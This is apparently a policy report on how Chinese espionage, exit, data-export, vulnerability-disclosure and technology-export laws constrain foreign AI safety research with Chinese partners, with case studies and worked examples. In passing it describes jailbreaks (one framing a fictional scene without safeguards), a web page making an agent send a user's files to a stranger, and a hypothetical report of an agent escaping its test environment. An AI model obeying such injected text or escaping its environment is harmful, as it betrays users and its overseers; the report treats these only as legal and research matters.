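Two cases made public in 2026 involve researchers. AsiaOne's *China detains US seismologist who has studied North Korean nuclear tests* (2026) was the first report that Youlin Chen, a Chinese-born American, was facing trial on spying charges. Officers had arrested him at Beijing airport in November 2024, after he visited family and academic institutions. According to The Pioneer's *China detains US Seismologist on espionage charges over nuclear test research* (2026), investigators repeatedly asked about his US-funded work on detecting North Korean nuclear tests. He had done this work with Chinese academics, using public data, and American authorities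 had cleared it for release. The US government considers him wrongfully detained, while China says it is following its laws.

Most public information about Chen comes from his wife, American officials and advocacy groups, and the Chinese authorities may have undisclosed evidence. On the known facts, though, his case is the most troubling one for AI safety, because technical work on whether countries keep agreements about advanced AI would resemble his work in several ways, including foreign government funding and Chinese co-authors.

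The other researcher is Min Zin, an American who leads a think tank on Myanmar. Reuters' *China arrests US scholar of Myanmar on suspicion of spying* (2026) reported that China's foreign ministry confirmed his arrest in June 2026 on suspicion of spying and endangering national security. A Czech citizen has been detained since the end of that month. AsiaOne's *Czech citizen detained in China faces espionage investigation* (2026) described that case as part of a dispute in which Beijing and Prague accused each other of espionage, so a visitor's nationality may matter as well as their conduct.

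There appears to be no published case of a foreigner prosecuted for AI safety research, even though many foreigners have visited Chinese laboratories and conferences during this period. This is somewhat reassuring, but Chen's detention stayed out of the news for about twenty months, so there may be unreported cases.

### Applying the law to safety research

The table compares what the wording could cover with the nearest published case. That the wording could cover an activity does not mean a prosecution is likely.

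| Activity | How the wording could apply | Nearest published case |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewing laboratory staff about training practices | Unpublished technical details could be "data related to national security or interests" | Capvision, where an expert went to prison |
| Surveying security at a developer | The same, plus the rules on foreign-related surveys | Mintz Group's penalty from the statistics bureau |
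| Asking about military use | The answers may well be state secrets | None known for AI; Chen's work on nuclear tests is the closest |
| Holding an unpublished incident report | Possession is an offence if the report is classified; other reports could still fall under Article 4 | None known |

Some interview questions about training are much riskier than others. How a team filters dangerous chemistry out of its training data is a fairly ordinary technical question, particularly if the laboratory has approved the interview and expects the answer to be published. Where the laboratory gets its chips is much more sensitive, because the answer could help the US enforce its export controls. A developer's training recipe may also be off limits, even if nobody thinks it affects national security, because since 2021 the Criminal Law has separately punished obtaining trade secrets for a foreign body.

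Former employees may be no easier to interview than current ones. The Counterespionage Law requires "key entities vulnerable to espionage" to supervise staff for a confidentiality period after they leave. It is not clear whether any AI developer has this status, and a former engineer may not want to discuss it.

Researchers surveying a developer's security might ask who can copy the model weights and how the company detects intruders. They would want to know whether the model is safe from theft, but the answers would also help a thief. A Chinese partner could run the survey under the proper licence and give the foreign team only combined results from several companies. These would be less detailed but would contain nothing very useful to an attacker.

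Questions about military use are the riskiest, and they rarely add enough to a safety study to justify asking them. Article 16 requires any Chinese citizen who discovers espionage to report it promptly, so a nervous interviewee may feel obliged to report the interview. Published procurement notices and journal articles are safer sources, although Chen's experience suggests that using public data can still be risky.

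An engineer might hand a visitor an unpublished report on an AI agent that escaped its test environment. If the report is classified, merely holding it is an offence. If it is unclassified, the main question is whether the engineer was allowed to share it, since Article 4 covers illegally providing material. Written permission from the laboratory is the best protection for both, though it would not settle whether the report affects national security. Sending the report home may also require approval under China's data rules. Someone who received a similar report elsewhere should not carry it into China on a laptop.

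### Official assurances and private caution

In October 2023 the Ministry of State Security tried to reassure foreigners by rejecting criticism of the law four days in a row, according to Global Times' *National security authorities refute speculations* (2023). It said the law targets "a very small number" of illegal and criminal acts and denied that risks to foreigners were rising. The few known cases fit that description, but the statement does not bind investigators or show researchers which questions are safe to ask.

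In November 2024 the US State Department lowered its travel warning for mainland China from "reconsider travel" to "exercise increased caution". The advisory still cited arbitrary enforcement of local laws, including exit bans, and listed academics among the foreigners whom officials had interrogated and detained.

The evidence on self-censorship among researchers predates the revised law. In a 2018 survey of more than 500 scholars of China, the political scientists Sheena Greitens and Rory Truex found that about 9 percent had been invited "for tea", a euphemism for an interview with the authorities, in the previous ten years. About 70 percent agreed that self-censorship was a concern in their field. Most respondents worked on society and politics, subjects more likely to offend the authorities than computer science, but the results still suggest that fear extends far beyond the people officials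 approach.

The law also gives Chinese institutions reason to be careful. They must guard against espionage, including by training their staff, and under Article 56 state security officers can order a careless institution to correct its failings and summon its leaders for a talk. The law does not penalize an institution for refusing a harmless interview, so an administrator who is unsure has good reason to refuse. Such refusals probably stop more AI safety interviews than detention does, and enforcement statistics would not record them.

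A foreign researcher can make approval easier by sending questions in advance, leaving out military topics and agreeing to let the laboratory check quotations, although the laboratory can then remove criticism. Where possible, researchers should keep names and recordings off any device that enters the country.

The purpose of the trip also has to match the paperwork. Under new border rules translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), immigration officers can ask travellers for electronic data to verify the purpose of their visit. A foreigner who makes a false statement in a visa application can face an entry ban of one to five years, and whoever wrote the invitation letter is responsible for its accuracy. Someone who enters on a conference invitation and then spends two weeks interviewing engineers therefore creates a risk for the host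 as well as for themselves.

### Limits on Chinese AI staff leaving the country

Holding interviews outside China, in Singapore or London for example, would keep a foreign interviewer out of reach of Chinese officers for the moment, but some of the Chinese researchers most worth interviewing now need permission to travel.

The travel controls have tightened in stages. In 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the authorities had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, but had not banned such trips. In May 2026 Bloomberg's *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent* reported that founders, researchers and executives at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed approval before any overseas trip. Officials were selecting people by their importance to the country as well as their rank, and it was unclear how many the rule covered.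 The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* added that employers were collecting researchers' passports. The claim is less certain for private firms, because Bloomberg mentions passport collection only at state-owned enterprises.

By late September, the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives needed approval even for short trips, according to another Bloomberg report summarised in *怕都跑去美國？ 北京擴大科技人才出境限制令 嚴防AI技術外流* (黃, 2026). The measures were not a blanket ban, and it was unclear whether they applied to the family of every restricted employee.

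The government has not published a rule that explains these approvals, and the reports rely on anonymous sources. At least two laws could be the basis. The State Secrets Law has long required people with access to state secrets to get approval before going abroad, and officials may be placing private AI staff in that group. The Counterespionage Law also allows an exit ban on a citizen who might harm national security, but it provides for individual decisions, not a standing approval system.

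The best-known exit ban concerned Manus, an AI company that began in China and moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion. While Chinese authorities investigated the deal, they barred two Manus co-founders from leaving China, according to a *Financial Times* report that Bloomberg cited. *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) reports that the authorities demanded in April 2026 that Meta unwind the purchase.

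The border regulation known as Order 841, which took effect on 15 September 2026, gives similar bans a firmer basis. Under Article 4, the commerce ministry and other departments can stop a Chinese citizen from leaving the country if that person has broken export-control or technology-trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The article's other exit bans last between six months and three years, but this one has no set limit. Officials must give written reasons for a ban unless disclosing them might affect national security or a criminal investigation. CISTEC, a Japanese body that advises companies on export controls, considers the article a clear legal basis for bans like the one on the Manus founders.

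Order 841 does not explain the wider approval system. 宋 and 管 (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, read it in *841 号令深度解读* as adding no general requirement for permission to leave. China's internet regulator has also told the public that the rules target illegal cross-border activity, not ordinary travellers (ABC News, *China can block citizens from leaving over national security*, 2026). An AI safety researcher is in most respects an ordinary traveller, but sharing restricted know-how at a workshop abroad could break the technology-trade rules that Article 4 enforces.

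The limits may also harm China's own aims. Bloomberg noted that they could push ambitious engineers to leave earlier in their careers. Nusca quotes Damien Ma, director of the think tank Carnegie China, as arguing that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent.

Foreign safety researchers will therefore have to conduct more interviews in China, where the Counterespionage Law applies most directly, or by video. A video call avoids the travel approvals, but the Chinese participant is still legally responsible for anything disclosed during it. The foreigner could also be held responsible on a later visit, because Article 4 covers people who seek the information from abroad.

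## Moving test data and vulnerability reports across the border

A foreign researcher can exchange files with a Chinese partner without visiting China, but China's data laws limit what the partner may send. For most test data, the limits depend on whether a file contains information about people and whether officials class it as important data, the legal category for data whose leak could harm national security or the public interest. Separate rules from 2021 cover reports of software flaws.

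### Three laws and three routes

The Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, sets basic security duties for network operators in China. Its first major amendment took effect on 1 January 2026 and is partly a response to risks from AI, according to the IP Helpdesk's *Regulating AI and Strengthening Legal Liability* (2025). The Data Security Law of 2021 created the system for grading data by importance. The Personal Information Protection Law, also from 2021, covers information about individuals. Under its Article 38, an organisation in China that needs to send such information abroad must normally use one of three routes, as China Briefing's *China Releases Certification Measures for Cross-Border Data Transfers* explains.

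The most demanding route is a security assessment of the transfer by the Cyberspace Administration of China. The sender applies through the provincial office. Once the Administration accepts the application, it has 45 working days to decide and can extend that period. An approval lasts three years.

A sender can instead sign a standard contract with the foreign recipient and file it with the provincial office. The Administration wrote the contract, and the parties cannot change its terms. Chinese law governs it, and the recipient must accept supervision by the Chinese regulator, which a foreign university's lawyers may object to.

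The remaining route is certification by an approved professional body. It had little practical use until the Administration and the market regulator issued detailed measures in October 2025, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Morgan Lewis' *China's Data Outbound Rules Update* (2025) treats these measures as completing the system. Certification probably suits a company with regular transfers better than a research group with one dataset.

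The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows* (2024) set the current thresholds. Each 1 January, senders restart their count of the people whose data they have sent abroad.

| What the sender transfers | Route |
|---|---|
| Ordinary personal information on fewer than 100,000 people | None |
| Ordinary personal information on 100,000 to 1 million people | Standard contract or certification |
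| Ordinary personal information on 1 million people or more | Security assessment |
| Sensitive personal information on fewer than 10,000 people | Standard contract or certification |
| Sensitive personal information on 10,000 people or more | Security assessment |
| Important data, in any amount | Security assessment |

Sensitive personal information includes data on health, finances, biometrics and precise movements. It has no minimum threshold, so sending even one patient's record abroad normally requires a contract or certification. Operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, generally need an assessment to send any personal information abroad. The sender must also tell the people concerned, obtain their consent where the law requires it and assess the effect on their privacy, even when the data covers too few people to require any of the three routes.

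In early 2026 the Administration clarified when a sender using contracts or certification must apply for an assessment. MLex's *Chinese regulator clarifies integration of outbound data transfers regimes* (2026) reports that the sender must apply once its transfers since 1 January pass the upper thresholds, and that the assessment then covers everything it sent under those routes. The thresholds apply to the whole organisation's transfers, so a professor who shares logs from 500 people could need an assessment because other departments of the university have already sent a lot.

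Regulators enforce these rules. Conventus Law describes a case in which the cyberspace authorities found that a property management company had broken the law by sending customers' accommodation records and financial account details abroad without using any of the routes. The police have also begun to examine data flows inside AI companies. According to National Business Daily's *公安部网安局：生成式人工智能安全，需要我们共同维护* (2026), police cybersecurity departments inspected registered AI models and services during 2026 and found that most operators concentrated on preventing unacceptable output and had little verifiable control over how data moved. The police ministry told companies to keep records of where data came from and how they used it. A developer that gives logs to a foreign tester should expect to have to explain the transfer.

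### How a laboratory knows that data are important

Article 2 of the 2024 provisions requires senders to identify and declare important data, but they need not apply for an assessment on that ground unless a government department or region has told them the data are important or has published a notice saying so.

The protection depends on the published lists, which are incomplete. A recommended national standard on classifying data took effect in October 2024, and in June 2026 the government announced plans for further standards to identify important data in particular industries. MLex's *China to narrow data-export restrictions with granular negative lists* (2026) names eight industries, including pharmaceuticals, seeds and aerospace, but not AI.

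The 2024 provisions let free trade zones publish a "negative list" of data that must go through one of the three routes. Data not on the list can leave freely. Han Kun's *北京自贸区数据出境负面清单解读（上篇）* (2024) describes Beijing's first list as covering five sectors, one of them AI training data. A new edition, issued on 11 May 2026, extended the system from the free trade zone to the whole city, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Cross-Border Data Transfer Negative List Measures Benefit Businesses Across Beijing* (2026).

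Two entries in the new list, the Beijing Municipal Government's *中国（北京）自由贸易试验区、国家服务业扩大开放综合示范区数据出境管理清单（负面清单）（2025 版）*, matter for safety research. One classes as important the "high-value sensitive data" from research and development that affect the industry's competitiveness, such as algorithm source code, foundation model data and test data. The other covers audio, images and text that could endanger national security, social stability or public health if leaked or misused. Much of the material produced by red teams, who test models by trying to make them misbehave, could fall under one of these entries.

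The notes to the list limit its AI section to AI companies that export training data, which they define as the samples used to train a model. Safety benchmarks are normally kept out of training, because a model that has seen the questions will score too well, so they fall outside the list under that definition. But the list's entries mention test data and product testing by name, and the list does not resolve the conflict. Red-team prompts fairly clearly become training data when a developer uses them to train its model to refuse.

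The list is more generous than the national rules on user data. An AI company that sends text abroad for model training or testing needs an assessment only when the text contains sensitive information on 100,000 people or more, ten times the national figure. For audio and images the threshold is 50,000. Below 10,000 people, the wording appears to exempt such transfers from the contract and certification routes as well. The company must still apply to use the list. Under the Beijing Municipal Government's *中国（北京）自由贸易试验区、国家服务业扩大开放综合示范区数据出境管理清单（负面清单）申报指南（2026版）* (2026), district officials check the application within ten working days and pass it to the city's internet office for a joint review. Public institutions such as universities can also apply, but it is unclear whether they can use the AI section, which was written for companies.

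According to Geopolitechs' *China's Final Data Security Risk Assessment Rules*, an organisation that accepts that it holds important data must assess its data security every year and send the report to its regulator within 20 working days. This gives laboratories a reason not to search their files thoroughly for important data.

### The exemption for academic cooperation

Article 3 of the 2024 provisions exempts data collected or generated in academic cooperation, among other activities, if the data contain no personal information or important data. The sender then needs no assessment, contract or certification.

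The exemption for academic cooperation mostly confirms a freedom that researchers already had. The three routes apply to personal information and important data, so a dataset with neither would hardly have needed one. The exemption is still useful because a cautious administrator can cite a published article of the provisions when approving a transfer. The provisions do not define "academic cooperation", but this usually does not matter, since a file with no restricted content can leave China however the project is classified.

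Article 4 may do more for joint testing. It lets a Chinese partner that processes personal information collected abroad send that information back without using any of the routes, as long as the partner has added no Chinese personal information or important data. For example, a London team could send British chat logs to Beijing for labelling and get them back.

Neither exemption switches off the espionage law or the export rules for model weights, source code and technical know-how.

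Chinese universities must also follow rules on scientific data. *科学数据跨境流动治理的现状、思考与展望*, by 王珺 and colleagues at the science ministry's evaluation centre, quotes the definition in the State Council's 2018 measures, which covers data from basic and applied research, experiments and testing that scientists use in research, including data derived from them. Evaluation results easily fit this definition. A project with Chinese state funding may come with duties to deposit data or get the institution's approval before sharing them, so the foreign partner should ask the lead institution about any such duties when the two sides draft their agreement.

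### Sending a test package from Beijing to London

Suppose the Beijing university in the earlier example, which is testing whether open-weight models help with biological weapons, wants to send its results to a research group in London. The package contains 500 red-team prompts, the models' answers, 200 questions about dangerous biology, and chat logs from 4,000 users of a Chinese chatbot, supplied by the chatbot's developer.

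| Item | Likely route | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team prompts | None | A prompt that exposes an undisclosed software flaw; use of the prompts as training data |
| Model outputs | None, after screening | Personal details or dangerous instructions in the answers |
| User logs | Standard contract or certification | 10,000 people or more, counting the university's other transfers |
| Dangerous-biology questions | Possibly a security assessment | Earlier publication of the questions; advice from the regulator that they are not important data |

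The prompts are the easiest to move across the border. The testers wrote them, they aren't about any particular person, and the academic exemption covers them if they contain no important data.

The outputs need more care because models sometimes repeat names and telephone numbers from their training data. A search will catch most of these details, which are likely to involve well under 100,000 people. If a model answered one of the biology questions correctly and in detail, the university should handle that answer the same way as the questions.

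User logs are the item most likely to stall the project. People tell chatbots about illnesses and debts, so the university should treat the logs as sensitive, and exporting those of 4,000 users would require a contract or certification. Consent may be a bigger problem than the paperwork, because the users probably did not agree to let a laboratory in London read their conversations, and someone would have to ask them. Anonymous data fall outside the law, but deleting account names does not make a conversation anonymous if the user has described their job, town and diagnosis. Remote access from London would not help, because the regulator counts it as an export. The simplest solution is for the Beijing team to analyse the logs itself and send only totals, such as how many users asked about pathogens and how often the model refused.

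The number of biology questions is irrelevant, because the rules on important data apply to any amount. Good biology questions can reveal useful information, such as which step of a process usually fails. Such text matches the public-health entry in Beijing's list quite closely. The university could reply that it is not an AI company, that the questions are not training data, and that nobody has told it they are important data, which Article 2 requires. This argument is reasonable, but the university would be unwise to rely on it for a file about biological weapons without first asking the Beijing internet office. Alternatively, each side could write its own questions and exchange only the scores. The comparison would be less exact, but it would still show whether both teams found the same model dangerous.

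The university should also send the items separately, because putting all four in one archive would delay the prompts until the biology questions are approved.

### The 2021 rules on software vulnerabilities

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use. China's internet regulator, industry ministry and police ministry jointly issued the Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products, which took effect on 1 September 2021. Digital Policy Alert's *Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities* lists them as still in force. According to Han Kun, they apply to companies that supply hardware or software, to network operators, and to organisations or individuals that discover, collect or publish information about flaws. The last group could include safety researchers who look for weaknesses in AI products.

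The rules forbid sharing undisclosed flaws with organisations or individuals abroad, except the product's maker. Schneier (2021) points out in *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits* that researchers in China can still warn a foreign company about a flaw in its own product. A Beijing researcher who finds a flaw in an American company's agent software can tell the company, but not the UK's AI Security Institute or a co-author in Toronto. If the flaw is in a Chinese company's software, the researcher can tell no one abroad until it becomes public.

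The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* reports that researchers also may not reveal details of a flaw before the product's maker has had a reasonable chance to release a fix. A paper that describes an unfixed flaw therefore has to wait, although security researchers elsewhere commonly follow the same practice.

According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, a product's supplier must report vulnerabilities to the Chinese government. Schneier wrote, less precisely, that the duty falls on anyone in China who finds one. The supplier has two days to report the flaw to the industry ministry's database, with the product's name, model and version, the technical details and the likely harm. The ministry passes the report on to other state cybersecurity bodies. A foreign tester who privately warns a Chinese developer about a flaw should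 therefore assume that the Chinese government will learn of it within two days. Some testers will not be comfortable with that, particularly if American or European users run the same software.

### Whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training. No Chinese authority appears to have said publicly whether the 2021 rules cover jailbreaks, and there seem to be no published enforcement cases.

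Official practice suggests a broad reading of "vulnerability". In December 2025 the state-affiliated academy CAICT launched a library of security vulnerabilities in AI products, under the guidance of the industry ministry's cybersecurity bureau. A notice carried by Webull, a trading platform, describes the library as part of the ministry's system for network products, alongside collections for industrial control systems and connected vehicles. In August 2026 the ministry said it wanted to build up the library and make good use of it, according to Cover News' *工信部：建好用好人工智能产品安全漏洞库* (2026). The police ministry's advice to AI companies, published on 6 December 2026, tells them to guard against "AI-specific vulnerabilities" as well as ordinary flaws. So at least two of the three bodies behind the 2021 rules now apply the word to AI, though neither has said that it includes a prompt that makes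 a chatbot misbehave.

The rules fit jailbreaks badly because they are written for a flaw in a particular version of a product, which the supplier can fix. A jailbreak often works on several companies' models at once, and it usually exploits what a model learned in training, so the supplier cannot remove it with a patch. Many AI companies exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability reporting programmes but accept reports of attacks that use hidden text to take control of an AI system.

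Some security bodies do record jailbreaks. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), an American organisation that publishes warnings about software flaws, issued a note on two jailbreaks that affected several AI services, and called both "systemic". One involved asking the model to imagine a fictional scene in which its safeguards did not exist. The note has no legal force in China, but it shows that a professional could reasonably call a jailbreak a vulnerability.

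Whether the ban applies probably depends more on the type of flaw than on what it is called. If a web page can make an AI agent send its user's files to a stranger, the agent has a vulnerability in the ordinary sense, and a Chinese researcher should assume that the ban applies. A prompt that makes a chatbot insult a politician is much more likely to fall under China's content rules. A reliable method for getting weapons advice from a deployed Chinese product falls between these two cases, and it is what foreign safety researchers most want to see. It is safer to tell the developer first and share the working prompt abroad only after the flaw has been fixed or made public. In the meantime, the partners can exchange success rates, which show how serious the problem is without showing how to cause it.

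Data law could separately restrict the same report. The car section of Beijing's list classifies undisclosed major vehicle vulnerabilities as important data. The AI section has no such entry, but "test data" could cover a detailed report on how a model fails.

### American data going to China

The US Justice Department restricts transfers in the other direction. Its rule, 28 CFR Part 202, limits access to Americans' data by "countries of concern", including China, and by "covered persons" (Federal Register, *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data*, 2025). Covered persons include Chinese companies and universities, their employees, and people who live mainly in China. The rule took effect in April 2025. According to Health Law Advisor's *DOJ's Final Rule on Bulk Data Transfers* (2025), enforcement began on 8 July after a 90-day grace period.

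The rule applies when the data pass a threshold within twelve months.

| Type of data | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Human genomic data | More than 100 Americans |
| Other biological profiles, such as protein data | More than 1,000 Americans |
| Biometric identifiers | More than 1,000 Americans |
| Precise location | More than 1,000 American devices |
| Health data | More than 10,000 Americans |
| Financial data | More than 10,000 Americans |
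| Linked identifiers, such as a name with a device number | More than 100,000 Americans |

The rule sets no minimum volume for some data about the US government and its staff. It also covers anonymised and encrypted data, and in this respect is stricter than Chinese law.

The rule also covers only four kinds of transaction, listed in the University of Utah's *DOJ Bulk Access Data Rule*: data brokerage and agreements with vendors, employees or investors. Data brokerage means selling or licensing data, or a similar commercial deal, and the rule generally prohibits it with covered persons. The other three are usually legal if the American side meets government security standards, unless they give access to bulk human genomic data. A Berkeley researcher who shares chat logs with a Tsinghua colleague and gets nothing in return is therefore probably outside the rule. Hiring a Beijing company to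 label the same logs is a vendor agreement. An exchange in which each side gives the other its users' logs is harder to classify, because access to the Chinese logs could count as payment.

The University of Utah notes that the rule also does not apply when a covered person gives an American access to data, so an American laboratory could receive the Beijing package without breaching it.

The one broad exemption for research covers transactions under a grant, contract or other agreement with the US government. An example in the regulation, as reproduced on CustomsMobile, is a hospital with a federal grant to study Americans' genomes. UC Merced's *DOJ Bulk Data Rule* warns its researchers that the scope of the exemptions depends on how the government interprets them. Other exemptions cover certain clinical trials and drug approvals, which are rarely relevant to AI safety.

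When the Justice Department issued the rule, it discussed an exemption for research without federal money but did not create one. Much AI safety work depends on private foundations, so a federally funded team may be able to share data that a charity-funded team cannot, if the transfer is part of a covered transaction. This difference will rarely come up, because red-team prompts and benchmark scores contain no personal data, and a study of whether AI helps novices in a laboratory involves far fewer than 10,000 people. Large sets of real conversations do need checking, as do tests of biological models that use human genomes, where data from 101 Americans are enough to reach the threshold. Utah and Stanford University's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* both tell researchers to contact a central office before they share data that reach the thresholds.

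## Chinese models and know-how: the October 2026 export proposal

China's data rules restrict files based on the information they contain about people or national security. Separate laws cover technology, including model weights, source code and know-how, and can block a transfer that the data rules allow. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed extending these laws to the most capable Chinese AI models, and ordered exporters to start registering some transfers immediately.

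### Prohibited, restricted and free technology

The Export catalogue bans the export of some technologies and requires a licence for others. Any other technology can be exported without a licence, though the exporter must register the contract, according to a July 2025 commerce ministry statement translated in Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*. Most methods that safety researchers share, such as a way of grading a model's refusals, probably fall in this last group.

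AI entered the catalogue in August 2020, three weeks after President Trump's order against TikTok. According to Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China*, the ministries restricted technology for AI interfaces and personalised recommendations. A 2022 draft narrowed the interface entry to Chinese and minority languages. The catalogue shrank from 164 items to 134 in 2023, according to Covington's *China Revises Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2023).

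China uses a different statute, the Export Control Law, to control dual-use items, which are goods, technology and services with both civilian and military uses. The commerce ministry also publishes the separate control lists for this system, according to Orrick's *China Issues Regulation on Export Control of Dual Use Items* (2024). When the ministries revised the catalogue in July 2025, their announcement assigned dual-use technologies to the export control system.

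Under the technology rules, an export is a transfer out of China. Article 2 of the Export Control Law also covers a Chinese person or organisation providing a controlled item to a foreigner, even at a meeting in Beijing. AI tools that find software flaws have obvious military uses, so the ministries could one day move them to the dual-use lists. Showing one to a foreign visitor might then need a licence.

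### The duty to register, which already applies

The Ministry of Commerce's Announcement No. 48 (商务部 2026) has two parts. The first is a draft that would add 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. The public could comment on it until 15 November. The second requires anyone exporting these technologies to register first. It has applied since 16 October and will last until a revised catalogue takes effect.

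The ministries do not appear to have published a final catalogue by early December. The December 2022 draft took a year to become final, but the final version took effect immediately. A developer sending material abroad over several months could therefore start to need a licence partway through.

Exporters register on the ministry's online platform and must decide for themselves whether their technology is on the draft list. On the form, they state who will receive the technology, in which country, for what use and at what expected price. They must register when they transfer ownership to someone abroad or license Chinese technology for use abroad. The duty also applies when a foreign party becomes the technology's owner or takes control of it, and the ministry can add other situations by notice.

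The proposal also covers exports that had begun but not finished by 16 October. If a developer had agreed to license five versions of a listed model to a London laboratory and had sent two by that date, it would have to register before sending the other three.

The announcement does not require exporters to wait for approval after registering. According to Yuyuan Tantian's *"中国AI禁令"是怎么回事* (2026), within a week DeepSeek and the developer MiniMax had registered, then released technology openly and licensed it abroad. Yuyuan Tantian is a state-media account with an interest in showing that the system works. Both companies are also prominent, and a small laboratory with no export lawyer may find registration harder.

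### What the draft would restrict or ban

The table lists the draft's AI entries that matter most to safety researchers, as described by Yuyuan Tantian, the commerce ministry and the Chinese magazine Nanfengchuang, in *跑不了了，中国"AI禁令"震动全球* (2026).

| Technology | Restricted (licence needed) | Prohibited |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Core technology of a model that took at least 10^26 operations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten; any model trained on important data | Any model trained on core data |
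| Agents | Planning, coordination or tool use above set levels | The same technology, if built specially or mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work |
| Cyber tools | AI-assisted discovery of software flaws | AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code |

A large model has to meet only one of the three numerical tests. The figure of 10^26 operations refers to the computing used in training. A US rule of January 2025 on exporting model weights, since withdrawn, used the same number. Core data are the most tightly protected class in Chinese data law, above important data. The two data tests apply to models of any size.

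A developer knows how many operations and parameters its model has, but the model's world ranking depends on its competitors and on who does the ranking. Neither Yuyuan Tantian nor Nanfengchuang identifies the ranking that officials would use. The ranking test could matter more to safety researchers than the other two because it selects the models they most want to examine, including fairly small ones. A model could also lose its restricted status as others overtake it.

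Nanfengchuang applied the tests to current models. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. The magazine concluded that the proposal would not in practice restrict the open versions of the Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek models, because they are already public, but would restrict ERNIE 5.0, which Baidu has kept closed.

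The agent entry covers programs that use a model to carry out a task in several steps. It would restrict technology that meets any one of three descriptions. The first is planning technology that can split a job into a chain of at least 20 subtasks, with 80 percent accuracy in the splitting and 90 percent success in the subtasks. The other two are coordinating at least 60 agents at once and using at least 200 outside tools, each with its own performance levels. The levels do not look very demanding by the standards of late 2026, so the entry could cover a lot of ordinary agent software.

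The cyber entries are the closest to safety work. Testers often measure whether a model can write malware or find security flaws, and they build software around the model to bring out its full ability. Sending that software abroad might transfer technology, though sending the test scores would not. The biomedical part of the draft would also ban exports of certain pathogen technology, so a joint study of AI and biological weapons would have to keep such material out of its shared files.

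### Using a model and handing it over

In the commerce ministry's 16 October Q&A, a spokesperson said that however a Chinese company offers a model abroad, the test is whether restricted technology leaves China.

A company may let foreigners use a restricted model through an app, a website, a software subscription or an API, a connection that lets a customer's program send requests to the model. None of these is a technology export, and neither are lightweight versions that run on a user's own device. The exemption for lightweight versions is harder to reconcile with the test, because some weights then leave China. The spokesperson did not say how small a version must be to count as lightweight.

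Installing a restricted model on computers abroad is a technology export and would need a licence. If a company installs the model in its own overseas cloud, where it keeps control, the licence could be automatic.

Automatic licences would also cover open-source releases, joint research that uses overseas resources, and work on international standards. The ministry expects to issue them almost as soon as exporters apply. It promises further help for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organisation, an intergovernmental body that China proposed in 2025.

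The exemption for services mentions only restricted models. The ministry did not say whether foreigners could use an API to access a model trained on core data, and a developer would be wise to ask before allowing it. The exemption does not apply to American models, which are subject to separate US orders.

### Technology that is already public

The announcement excludes technology already in the public domain through open-source release, academic papers or similar routes. Foreign researchers can therefore keep downloading and testing published Chinese models of any size, and the developer does not need a licence each time.

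Before a developer first releases a restricted model, the technology is not public, which is presumably why DeepSeek and MiniMax registered beforehand. Under the draft, the developer would need an automatic licence for that release, and the exclusion would apply from then on.

The exclusion covers only what the developer has published. Companies that post a model's weights often keep their training data and much of their training code private. A researcher who asks such a company how it trained the model to refuse dangerous requests may be asking for unpublished technology.

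The proposal is less clear about unpublished papers. The ministry promises automatic licences for open-source releases, but neither the announcement nor the question-and-answer page mentions drafts. If a Beijing scientist sends a co-author in Toronto an unfinished paper about training a top-ten model, the technology reaches Canada before it is public. Posting the paper online first might avoid this problem, but the ministry might treat the posting itself as an export. Most safety papers report tests and results and would contain no listed technology, so the question should arise only for those that explain in detail how a leading model was built.

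### Three ways to study the same model

Suppose a Beijing developer has trained a model with 2.5 trillion parameters, without using important or core data, and plans to publish the weights in two months. A London non-profit wants to study the model before then.

**Testing through the API.** The developer gives the London team an account, and the team sends its questions through the API. According to the ministry's page, this is not technology export, and none of the listed reasons for registering obviously applies. The same is probably true if the developer provides a version without safety filters, since the weights stay on its own servers. The rules on data and vulnerabilities still apply to any logs or flaw reports the developer sends to London. If the developer also sends its agent software to help with the tests, it should check that software against the agent entry.

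The London team may want the weights so that it can study the model's internal workings, which an API does not normally show. The developer would usually send them under a licence agreement, so it now has to register. It should register even if the licence is free, because the announcement sets no minimum price.

Once the draft takes effect, the developer would also need an export licence. It might not get an automatic one, because the model would run on the London team's computers instead of the developer's cloud. The developer could put the model in its own cloud in Singapore and give the team deep access there. The two sides could also apply for the automatic licence for joint research, if both really do some of the work. The simplest course is to wait two months and download the published weights, but by then any warning would come too late to delay the release.

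Under Order 841, a breach of the technology-trade rules can lead to an exit ban for the developer's staff.

**Learning the training methods.** The two teams might instead work together in Beijing on making the model refuse dangerous requests, and a Chinese engineer might explain how the company trained it. None of the listed reasons for registering expressly covers that conversation, because nobody transfers ownership or signs a licence. But if the project agreement lets the London team use the method at home, that clause may well be a licence to use Chinese technology abroad.

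After the draft takes effect, it would matter whether the method belongs to the model's "core technology" and whether it leaves China. A visitor could take it out in written notes, and the existing regulations already treat economic and technical cooperation as a form of export. The automatic licence for joint research depends on the use of overseas resources, so a project run entirely in Beijing could face more paperwork than one that uses computers in London.

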